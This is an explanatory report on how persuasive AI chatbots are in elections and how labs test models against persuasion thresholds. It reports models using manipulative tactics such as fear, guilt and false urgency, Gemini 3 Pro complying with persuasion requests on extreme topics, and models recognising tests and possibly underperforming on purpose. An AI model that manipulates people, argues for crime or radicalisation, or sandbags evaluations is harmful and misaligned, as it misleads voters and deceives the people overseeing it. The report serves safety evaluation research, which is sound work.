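Voters are poorly placed to check claims themselves. In the 2026 experiments that pitted AI against debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. A conversation can also mislead even if a fact-checker approves every sentence because, as Rand pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), arguments built on accurate claims can "still mislead by omission".

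### Candidates and ballot measures

Candidates are a harder test than policies because people usually know less about a policy than about the party they support. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, then asked how the participant would vote if the election were held that day. The table gives the effect on stated votes for the candidate the chatbot supported.

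| Election | Candidate | Effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

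Lin and colleagues used an unusual baseline. They compared people who had talked to a chatbot supporting a candidate with people who had talked to one supporting the rival, so each figure combines the push towards a candidate with the push away from that candidate. The change from before a conversation to after it was smaller: 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. A developer that compared people who talked to its model with people who had no conversation would get numbers closer to these.

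The American effects are much smaller than those in the other countries. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that general-election voters are hard to persuade. Party loyalty may be the reason, but Lin and colleagues did not set out to explain the difference between countries.

The researchers tested whether facts mattered by telling some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the gain for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, but made no clear difference for Carney or in Poland. Facts may still have helped in those cases, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

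A campaign can also gain votes by getting its existing supporters to the polls. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting among Trump supporters by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised it among Harris supporters by 2.4. There was little room for improvement because the typical participant already claimed to be 100% certain to vote. In Canada, neither chatbot had a clear effect overall. Among Carney supporters who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot, the stated likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points for those who began below 100% and fell by 1.2 for those who began at 100%. Some of both changes would happen without a chatbot, because a person who starts at 100% can only stay there or go down, and people who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a higher one the next time.

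In the fourth experiment, the conversations also shifted people's views on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise certain psychedelic substances. Lin and colleagues point out that the shifts in all four settings were larger than those researchers usually report for political advertising. However, that comparison relies on advertising experiments conducted with other participants at other times.

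Participants in the experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would hold in real political environments (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots directly with advertisements, testing seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. They asked whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition and whether the federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. In August, the chatbots moved support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Chatbots arguing against the minimum wage increase moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an adjusted 5.9 for an advertisement.

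An earlier study of Claude 3.5 in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that newer models have become more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Within the study's limits, the immigration result is solid because researchers randomly assigned people in the same survey to a chatbot or a video, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

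The minimum-wage result is weaker. A technical fault made the video appear as a blank page, so the researchers used a benchmark from the earlier study, in which an advertisement had moved opinion by 9.7 points. They gave more weight to the earlier participants who resembled the new ones, which lowered the estimate to 5.9. That correction is reasonable, but without it the chatbots' lead would shrink from 7.7 points to 3.9.

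The chatbots may have outperformed the video because they argued better, because they could answer objections, or because they had far more time. In a typical conversation of seven turns, the chatbot wrote 614 words, while a narrator speaking at 150 words a minute would say only 75 to 150 words in the video. A campaign may not care which explanation is right, provided it can get people to talk for that long, but a developer would, because a limit on message length would help only if the chatbots' advantage came from the amount of argument.

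The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues help separate these explanations. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, with no conversation, moved opinion by about 7 points. A conversation with the same model was more persuasive than the message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The message alone, which a campaign could print on a leaflet, therefore achieved around two thirds of the conversation's effect.

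Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found even less benefit from conversation. In their two studies, neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who had tens of thousands of participants, because a three-point advantage is hard to detect without thousands.

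Chen, Kalla and Le asked participants for their opinions on a five-point scale, then reduced the answers to yes or no. On immigration, any support counted as 1, and opposition or a neutral answer counted as 0. A move from neutral to mild support therefore counted as a full change of opinion, while a move from strong to mild opposition did not count. This makes the results easy to understand, but a 20-point effect does not mean that a fifth of participants reversed their views.

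### Which model persuades most?

Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model in both experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le. GPT and Gemini followed, and Grok was usually last, but the differences among GPT, Gemini and Grok were sometimes tiny. In August, Grok 4 trailed GPT-4.1 by 0.2 points on immigration and led it by 1 point on the minimum wage.

The ranking also depended on the prompt. Chen, Kalla and Le reused the facts-and-evidence prompt from the 2025 experiments and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. These are the November results in percentage points, averaged over both issues and both sides of each argument:

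| Model | Plain prompt | Facts-and-evidence prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 had the highest score with the plain prompt and the lowest with the facts-and-evidence prompt. If a developer set a limit of 15 points, GPT-5 would exceed it with the first prompt and fall well below it with the second. The margins of error for the separate prompts are wide, roughly 5 to 11 points either side, but GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the facts-and-evidence prompt in August. A prompt that makes one model most persuasive can apparently make another less so, and a test with one standard prompt would therefore not treat developers equally.

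To find out why, Chen, Kalla and Le had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Opinions changed most in conversations that urged people to act, for example by calling a state representative, and GPT-5 urged action unusually often under the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers made no visible difference. Opinions changed less in conversations that challenged the participant's position.

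These are only correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest calling a representative once somebody has started to agree, and to argue with somebody who is resisting. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the 2025 finding that facts drive persuasion. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without being asked, so that asking for more adds little.

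All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people 26.2 points towards supporting the two policies and 11.8 points towards opposing them, and the other models showed a similar gap. The models may make better liberal arguments, or opponents of these two policies who take online surveys may be easier to move. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view, so the liberal arguments went only to people who opposed the policies and the conservative arguments only to people who supported them.

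The candidate experiments show no consistent tilt of this kind. The pro-Harris chatbot was slightly more persuasive than the pro-Trump one, but in Canada the Conservative, Poilievre, gained slightly more than the Liberal, Carney. To treat parties equally, a developer would have to measure persuasion in both directions on more than two issues.

### Human persuaders and newer models

Comparing an AI model with a video doesn't separate the effect of the persuader from the effect of the format. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had people and AI models persuade through the same chat window, and the models were more persuasive than both debaters and professional canvassers. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. They were paid £140 an hour and had a week to prepare, but the models still moved opinion 5.9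 points more than they did.

Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. So the average effect did not come only from people agreeing a little more with what they already believed.

The AI models' lead over human persuaders again seems to come mainly from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of a human debater, they made about 12 and lost their lead. People may do better by telephone or face to face, where typing speed doesn't matter, or with someone they know. The experiments didn't test the effect of knowing someone, since all the persuaders were strangers.

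The newest models in these experiments, which include GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all the conditions in the 2025 experiments. These two figures don't show how much of the increase came from better models, because the 2026 experiments used the facts-and-evidence prompt throughout and the debaters had picked the issues they expected to argue most persuasively. The last conversations took place in May 2026, so neither figure covers models released since then.

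### How long the effects last

In the first of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. In the 2026 experiments, 14% remained after five to ten months.

The AI effect declined steeply, but human persuasion faded at least as fast. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI effect of 1.9 points was still detectable, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. Its persistence also counts against the suspicion that participants had originally only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since there would then be little reason for any difference to last for months.

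The month-long figures are more useful to a campaign, since it can choose to contact voters in the last weeks and could contact them more than once. The follow-ups measured the effect that remained months after the conversations ended, but a voter with a campaign's number can text the chatbot whenever a question comes up. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

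### From opinions to actions

Opinions matter to a campaign mainly because they lead people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation. People who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In a second experiment with prompts designed to produce action, the difference was 19.7 points.

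Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation across the tested conditions between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing a petition. The facts-and-evidence prompt was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst of the eight strategies at getting people to sign it, at 16.2 points. Prompts that helped people plan when and how they would act did better (21.2 points), as did a prompt that combined all the techniques (23.7 points).

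That finding rests on 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which left little variation to explain. But if the finding holds, the model that is best at getting people to act could stay under a threshold based only on opinion change.

A likely explanation is that persuasion and mobilisation work on different people. Opinions moved most among participants who did not already support the petition, while signatures rose most among existing supporters. Lin and colleagues found the same split in the United States, where chatbots won over some voters from the opposing side and made voters on the side they argued for more likely to turn out.

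A similar effect appeared in donations, at least at first. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. When participants got another £1 four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

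Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is easy, especially for someone already taking a paid survey at a computer. Voting takes more effort, and voting for another party may mean going against a lifelong loyalty.

### What is known about votes

American states keep public records of who voted, so researchers can study turnout without surveys. Because the choice of candidate is secret, researchers studying it have to ask voters or compare results between areas. Ordinary campaign texts, with no AI, raised turnout in the 2018 midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per thousand people, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*.

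There is no comparable figure for AI chatbots. University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes one field experiment with real voters, planned for Brazil's elections in October 2026. Participants who distrust electoral institutions will have short AI conversations on WhatsApp, and the researchers will test whether these reduce belief in conspiracies and strengthen trust in the democratic process, not whether they change votes.

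Conversations in a campaign are also much shorter than those in a survey. One vendor told NPR that 5% to 10% of the people it texts respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. So between one in 200 and one in 50 of the people it contacts have a conversation like those in the experiments. Those people are probably more interested in politics than average, and may have already made up their minds.

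Voters would also hear from the other side, which might warn them that the chatbot is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this by having ChatGPT try to talk people out of common economic misconceptions in three rounds of conversation. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

A simple warning also seems to help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers showed some participants a general warning before a model tried to change their views, and in one study also told some of them about the model's specific motives. By contrast, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a disclosure that told people only that they were talking to an AI, and it made no immediate difference. Who a chatbot works for may matter more to voters than the fact that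 it is an AI.

Campaigns could learn more by running their own trials, but simply comparing turnout between voters they text and voters they don't would fail because too few people reply. Suppose Defend Our Courts had sent its texts to a random half of the 1.1 million Wisconsin voters on its list and then compared turnout in the two halves. The margin of error would have been about 0.2 points either way. If the chatbot raised turnout by 4 points among the 0.9% who replied, turnout across the texted half would have risen by less than 0.04 points, and the trial would almost certainly have missed the increase.

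A better trial would start with the people who reply. The campaign could randomly connect half of them to the persuasive chatbot and the other half to one that only gives polling dates and places. Enough people replied in Wisconsin to put 5,000 in each group. The margin of error would then be about 2 points, small enough to detect a 4-point effect on turnout. The campaign would still have to ask people whom they voted for.

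## How can a lab test whether a model has reached a persuasion threshold?

A developer has to judge whether a new model has reached the threshold before any campaign uses it, so the developer can't wait for a trial with real voters. It can run games between models, conversations with simulated users, comparisons with human writers, or experiments on people whose opinions may change. The more realistic tests cost more and take longer, which is a problem for a company that releases a new version every few months.

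### Games between models

MakeMeSay, a test developed at OpenAI, is a word game for two chatbots. One, the attacker, receives a secret codeword and has to get the other, the defender, to say it. The attacker can't use the word itself. If the codeword were "umbrella", the attacker might describe a wet holiday and ask what to pack. The attacker loses if the defender has not said the word after 15 turns or if the defender guesses the codeword.

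A lab can run thousands of these games overnight under identical conditions. The games test whether a model can steer a conversation while hiding its purpose, a skill useful for manipulation. But nobody's opinion changes, and the score depends partly on the defender, which may be much easier or harder to lead than a voter.

MakeMeSay is the only test of harmful manipulation in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Grok 4 won 13% of games and Grok 4.20 won 8%, with a non-reasoning version of Grok 3 Mini as the defender. xAI argued that the game is a particularly simple test of manipulation, so a model that plays it badly does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

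This does not follow, because a good persuader can be bad at the game. Grok 4 won only 13% of its games, yet it persuaded more people than a campaign video did in the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le. Grok 4.20 was among the models that moved opinion by about 13 points in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Those models argued openly for a policy and supplied a lot of information, a very different task from tricking a chatbot into saying "umbrella".

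The fall from 13% to 8% is also hard to interpret. xAI does not state how many games the models played. If each played 100, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points either way, more than the fall itself. Grok 4.20 may also have become less willing to deceive, since its dishonesty rate on a separate test that puts models under pressure to lie was 27%, compared with 43% for Grok 4. We cannot tell whether 8% is poor by human standards either, because xAI gives human results for its biology tests but none for this game.

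A very high score would be more informative. If a model beat capable defenders in nearly every game, its developer would have good reason to test it on people. The game is therefore an inexpensive way to identify models that may have reached the threshold, but a low score is not enough to clear a model for political use.

### Simulated users

A lab can also have the model under test talk to a second model playing a person with a decision to make, then have another model grade the transcript. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes such a test. In some conversations, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro only to help the simulated user decide. In others, they told it to win the user over to a particular position and gave it a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro under both sets of instructions.

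Simulated users are better suited to measuring propensity than efficacy. A grader can measure how often a model tries to frighten people or make them feel guilty from the model's messages alone. But the lab would have to rely on a model's prediction of how a person would react to judge whether those tactics work.

Even a model's measured propensity to manipulate can change when the users are simulated. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with real and simulated participants and found manipulative tactics more often in the simulated conversations. They think this is because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. A lab that compares two models should therefore use the same kind of user for both.

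The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether a model will try to persuade someone, regardless of whether it succeeds. The tester asks the model to talk a simulated user into something, and an automated grader records whether the model tried. The topics range from ordinary disputes to serious crimes. In the first round of tests, many leading models readily complied when researchers simply asked them to persuade people to commit a crime.

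*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request without a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safety training.

Outside testers working for Google seem to have reached a more reassuring conclusion. They sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found that few of the responses were overtly harmful. Both results may be right, because a grader looking for overtly harmful language might pass a calm, well-written case for joining an extremist group, even though it is an attempt to persuade. The two tests also used different prompts, so neither figure measures the model's general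 rate of compliance.

A test of refusals is useful if a developer has banned campaign chatbots and wants to know whether the model complies. It is less useful for deciding whether to permit them, because campaigns want their chatbots to persuade, and a model that refuses to recruit for terrorists can still argue very effectively for a candidate. For that decision, the developer needs to know which tactics the model uses and how much it changes voters' views.

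### Comparison with human writers

OpenAI's ChangeMyView test is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI collected posts and human replies from the forum, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters scored how persuasive each reply was. A model's percentile is the chance that a randomly chosen reply from the model scores higher than a randomly chosen human reply. If the model's reply scores higher in 82 of 100 random pairings, the model is at the 82nd percentile.

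OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI treated anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman.

This test compares models with people, as the persuasion scale in OpenAI's first framework required. But it records how persuasive raters find an argument, not whether they change their minds. Someone who opposes gun control can admire an argument for it and still oppose it. The test also covers only single replies, so it doesn't measure whatever a model gains by answering objections.

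The percentile becomes less useful as models improve. A model whose replies are all slightly better than the best human reply scores 100, and so does one whose replies are twice as good. The human comparison group is whoever happened to reply on Reddit, so a high percentile doesn't show that a model would be more persuasive than a professional campaigner. Because the posts and replies are public, a model may also have seen some of them in training.

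A developer could set a limit at, say, the 95th percentile, but it would not know how many points of opinion change that limit represents. To find out, it has to measure people's opinions before and after they encounter the model.

### Google's experiment with people

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's persuasiveness on 610 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some had a conversation of several turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers had also given the chatbot a set of optional manipulative tactics. The other participants read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position on the same topic.

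Each person rated the direction and strength of their opinion numerically before and after. The researchers also measured behaviour by asking whether people would sign a petition or donate money to a relevant cause. An ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by academics from outside the company, approved the study.

The flashcards are a more demanding baseline than a neutral chat because they also argue for one side. If the chatbot and the cards had produced the same result, the chatbot would have been no more persuasive than the cards, but both might still have changed many people's minds.

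Google reported the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds in the chatbot group by the odds in the flashcard group. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance gives odds of 0.25. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives 3.6 as the highest ratio for belief change for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

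A ratio of 3.6 does not mean that 3.6 times as many people changed their minds. What it means in percentage points depends on how well the flashcards worked:

| Flashcard readers who changed their view | Chatbot users who changed their view, at an odds ratio of 3.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 11 points |
| 20% | 47% | 27 points |
| 50% | 78% | 28 points |

Google's method sorts people into those who changed and those who didn't, so these differences also can't be read as points on an opinion scale. Akbulut and colleagues, who describe the method in more detail, count a reversal when somebody crosses the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 100 in the direction the chatbot or the cards argued for. Moving from 49 to 51 therefore counts, but the much larger move from 5 to 45 does not. A developer whose limit was 10 points on an opinion scale could not tell from an odds ratio whether a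 model had exceeded it.

Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures by a statistically significant margin, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. The two models did not differ significantly from each other. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not near its alert threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it tested in Deep Think mode, a setting that gives the model more time to reason. Neither document gives the odds ratio that would trigger the alert, so an outsider can't tell how close 3.6 was.

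Google has since expanded the manipulation section of its safety reports from about four pages for Gemini 3 Pro to about fourteen in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The newer section has separate headings for threat models, comparison with Google's critical capability level, independent outside testing, and elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do.

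### Manipulative tactics and their success

If models that manipulate more often also persuade more people, a lab could count manipulative tactics in transcripts instead of running most of the expensive experiments. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether this works. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India), with separate experiments in each country on public policy, investments and nutritional supplements. When Google DeepMind (2026) announced the results, it said the work is the basis for how Google tests its models for manipulation.

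The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The second group's chatbot also had a hidden goal, but the researchers gave it no such instructions and told it not to deceive people or make things up. The third group read one-sided cards. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

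The policy experiments also gave participants a chance to act. They could express interest in signing a petition and donate part of a bonus, £3 in the UK, to a civic organisation. The organisations were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards. Participants in the finance experiments could stake a bonus on their chosen investment, and those in the health experiments could give up part of theirs for a trial of a supplement.

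A language model then checked every chatbot reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, and attacks on an outside group. The researchers had first compared its judgements with thousands made by people. The chatbot with manipulative instructions used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other chatbot.

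| Subject | Chatbots compared with cards | Difference made by manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both strengthened and reversed more opinions, and led more people to agree to sign a petition | None detected |
| Finance | Both strengthened and reversed more preferences, and led more people to stake their bonus | More preferences strengthened |
| Health | The chatbot without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer preferences; the other reversed more | More preferences reversed |

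In the policy experiments, more than tripling the number of manipulative replies produced no detectable gain in persuasion. In the finance and health experiments, instructing the model to manipulate increased persuasion on one measure each. Counting manipulative tactics would not have predicted these results.

The tactics may partly cancel each other out. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on their surroundings. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did afterwards. These are correlations, so appeals to fear may have put people off, or the chatbot may have used them when people were already resisting.

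The result may also be partly due to chance. Each group had an average of about 1,100 people for each subject, so a difference of less than about 6 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome could easily go undetected. Manipulation may therefore help a little in political conversations, but the experiments make it unlikely that tripling manipulative replies has a large effect.

A lab that wants to prevent manipulation therefore has to measure it directly, and to do so in the country where a campaign would run. People in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy experiments, Indian participants strengthened their opinions less often but were more willing to sign petitions and donate. Google's release test of Gemini 3 Pro used participants in the UK, so it is weak evidence about a campaign in India, or even about one in the United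 States.

Experiments like these don't fully reproduce the danger they are meant to test for. Researchers can't ethically trick people into giving up their savings or their vote, so Akbulut and colleagues measured small stakes, such as part of a bonus. They also studied text conversations between one person and one chatbot. Researchers would need a different experiment to test a model that a campaign uses to write leaflets or produce videos.

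### How many people a test needs

The number of participants determines how small a difference an experiment can detect. Labs usually aim for 80% power, which means that if a difference of the chosen size really exists, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. For two groups of equal size, the approximate formula is:

people per group = 15.7 × variance ÷ (difference sought)²

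The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The figure of 15.7 starts from the usual 5% standard of significance, under which an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to meet that standard four times out of five, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. The square of 2.8 is about 7.85, which is doubled because both groups contribute random error.

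With a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the variance is 400. To detect a 2-point difference, a lab needs 15.7 × 400 ÷ 4, or about 1,570, people in each group.

| Difference sought | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | 126 |
| 5 points | 251 | 502 |
| 3 points | 698 | 1,396 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 1 point | 6,280 | 12,560 |

Halving the difference a test must detect quadruples the number of participants it needs. A small experiment can therefore show that a chatbot is 10 points more persuasive than a neutral chat, but not whether one chatbot is 2 points more persuasive than another.

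An experiment needs fewer participants if researchers also ask for people's opinions beforehand, because they can then account for where each person started. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, this adjustment removes 64% of the variance and cuts the required sample from 1,570 people to about 565. Sorting people into "changed" and "unchanged" makes the experiment less efficient, because it discards information about how far each person's opinion moved.

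Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro had 421 people in the chatbot condition and 189 in the flashcard condition. A test with groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 5 points if the standard deviation is 20. This was enough to show that the chatbots did better than the flashcards on most measures.

The comparison between the two models was probably weaker. The 421 and 189 add up to all 610 participants, so the two models apparently shared the 421. If they shared them equally, each model talked to about 210 people, and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was about 5.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found a 3.2-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o. On the same assumptions, Google's test would have detected a gap that small only a little more than a third of the time.

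### What "no significant difference" means

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were zero. If the data would not be surprising, there may be no difference, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

Suppose a developer has a limit of 10 points and an older model that scored 8. It tests a new model against the old one with 210 people each and finds the new one 1 point ahead. With a standard deviation of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +5. The developer can truthfully report no significant difference, even though the new model may be up to 5 points more persuasive, which would put it at 13. The older model's score also has a margin of error, which adds to the uncertainty.

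The developer should instead compare the new model with the baseline named in the threshold and check whether the whole confidence interval lies below the limit. If the new model's true effect is 8 points and the limit is 10, the gap is 2 points, and the developer again needs about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the model is under the limit. If the true effect is 3 points, about 130 people in each group would be enough, so a lab needs a large study only when a model's effect is close to the limit.

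Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a trend. If every new version added 3 points, small tests might show no significant difference at any step, even though the fourth new version was 12 points more persuasive than the original. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline helps prevent this. Google's flashcards can be that baseline if the cards, topics and kinds of participant stay the same.

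If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test will not reach the critical level. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level therefore has to cover both the progress expected between tests and the margin of error in the last test.

Google also doesn't necessarily repeat the full assessment for every later version of a model. It first checks whether the version has meaningful new capabilities, partly with general benchmarks. Those benchmarks may be a poor guide to persuasion, because the kind of extra training that made GPT-4o more persuasive might barely change a model's coding or reasoning scores.

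### Getting the model's best performance

An experiment with one set of instructions and tools may not show a model's full ability to persuade, which is what a threshold concerns. If the lab's instructions are worse than those a campaign would write, the score will be too low, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation. Google acknowledges the general problem in its framework, noting that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's own testers do, so it tries to test models with the extra tools and computing power that others are likely to add.

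It is hard to know in advance which prompt will make a model most persuasive. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, the prompt that made Claude more persuasive appeared to make GPT-5 less so. Google's instructions for Gemini 3 Pro offered the model manipulative tactics, but the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such tactics add little to persuasion. Google may therefore not have used the model's most persuasive prompt. Its prompt suits a threshold for manipulation, but a threshold for political use would also need a test with the most persuasive honest prompt.

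A lab could try many prompts in a small pilot, but it should then test the highest-scoring prompt again on new participants and use that score as the result. The highest pilot score is likely to be inflated by luck. For example, if eight prompts are equally good and the pilot measures each with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be almost 3 points too high on average.

Elicitation involves more than prompting. Campaign vendors can also choose among a model's draft replies (as Hackenburg and colleagues did), train the model to persuade, or run several copies of it together. Grok 4.20 is available in a multi-agent version, but xAI ran MakeMeSay only on the single-agent version. A lab doesn't have to test every combination, but it should test the strongest setup its customers could plausibly build.

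Safety training can also lower a score. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics made it repetitive and less engaging in the health experiments, where it persuaded least. A lab should also test a version without such restrictions to learn what the model is capable of, because a user may find a way round them. If the lab wants to know what a particular campaign chatbot would do, it should test the finished product with its safeguards on.

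### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In xAI's automated tests of how Grok behaves under pressure, Grok 4.20 produced text suspecting a test in 9% of cases, and Grok 4 in 10%. xAI notes that a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. These tests did not concern persuasion, but a contest over a secret codeword looks even less like ordinary work, so models may be more likely to recognise it as a test.

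A model that recognises a test will not necessarily change its behaviour, but if it does, it could avoid manipulative tactics because it expects a grader to look for them, or it could deliberately argue badly. Either would make it look safer than it is. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this problem, "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The part on manipulation has no such heading.

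Using human participants makes it somewhat harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, because a survey participant who asks about the minimum wage writes much as a voter would. The model's instructions are more likely to reveal the test, especially if they list manipulative tactics that no campaign would write down. A lab can reduce this risk by using a real vendor's instructions and software, with names and party details changed.

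A lab can also randomly assign conversations to realistic instructions or to instructions that openly mention a test. If the model persuades or manipulates less when the instructions mention a test, the lab has evidence that detecting a test changes the model's behaviour and that its ordinary results may be too low. Similar results are only mildly reassuring, because the model may have detected a test in both versions. This check needs as many participants as any other two-group comparison, so ruling out a 2-point effect would take thousands more people.

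## When does persuasive uplift count as dangerous?

A developer can accurately measure that its new model moves opinion 12 points further than a neutral chat and still not know whether that is dangerous. Some people think an effect of that size is dangerous whatever causes it, while others object only to deception. Some would compare the model with no message at all, others with a canvasser or a rival's model. People also disagree about whether the effect on each voter matters more than the number of voters a campaign can reach, and whether the danger disappears if both sides have the same tool.

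### Strength or means

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al.) distinguishes outcome harm from process harm. Outcome harm is a bad result of persuasion, such as an eating disorder that someone develops after an AI gives them sound reasons to eat more healthily. Process harm comes from the way the persuasion works. Manipulation causes process harm by bypassing a person's judgement, even if the person ends up making a good choice. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm, for instance when the listener lacks an important fact.

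A chatbot that frightens a voter with an invented pension cut causes a process harm even if she would have voted the same way anyway, but persuading her with accurate and relevant facts does not, even if she later regrets her vote.

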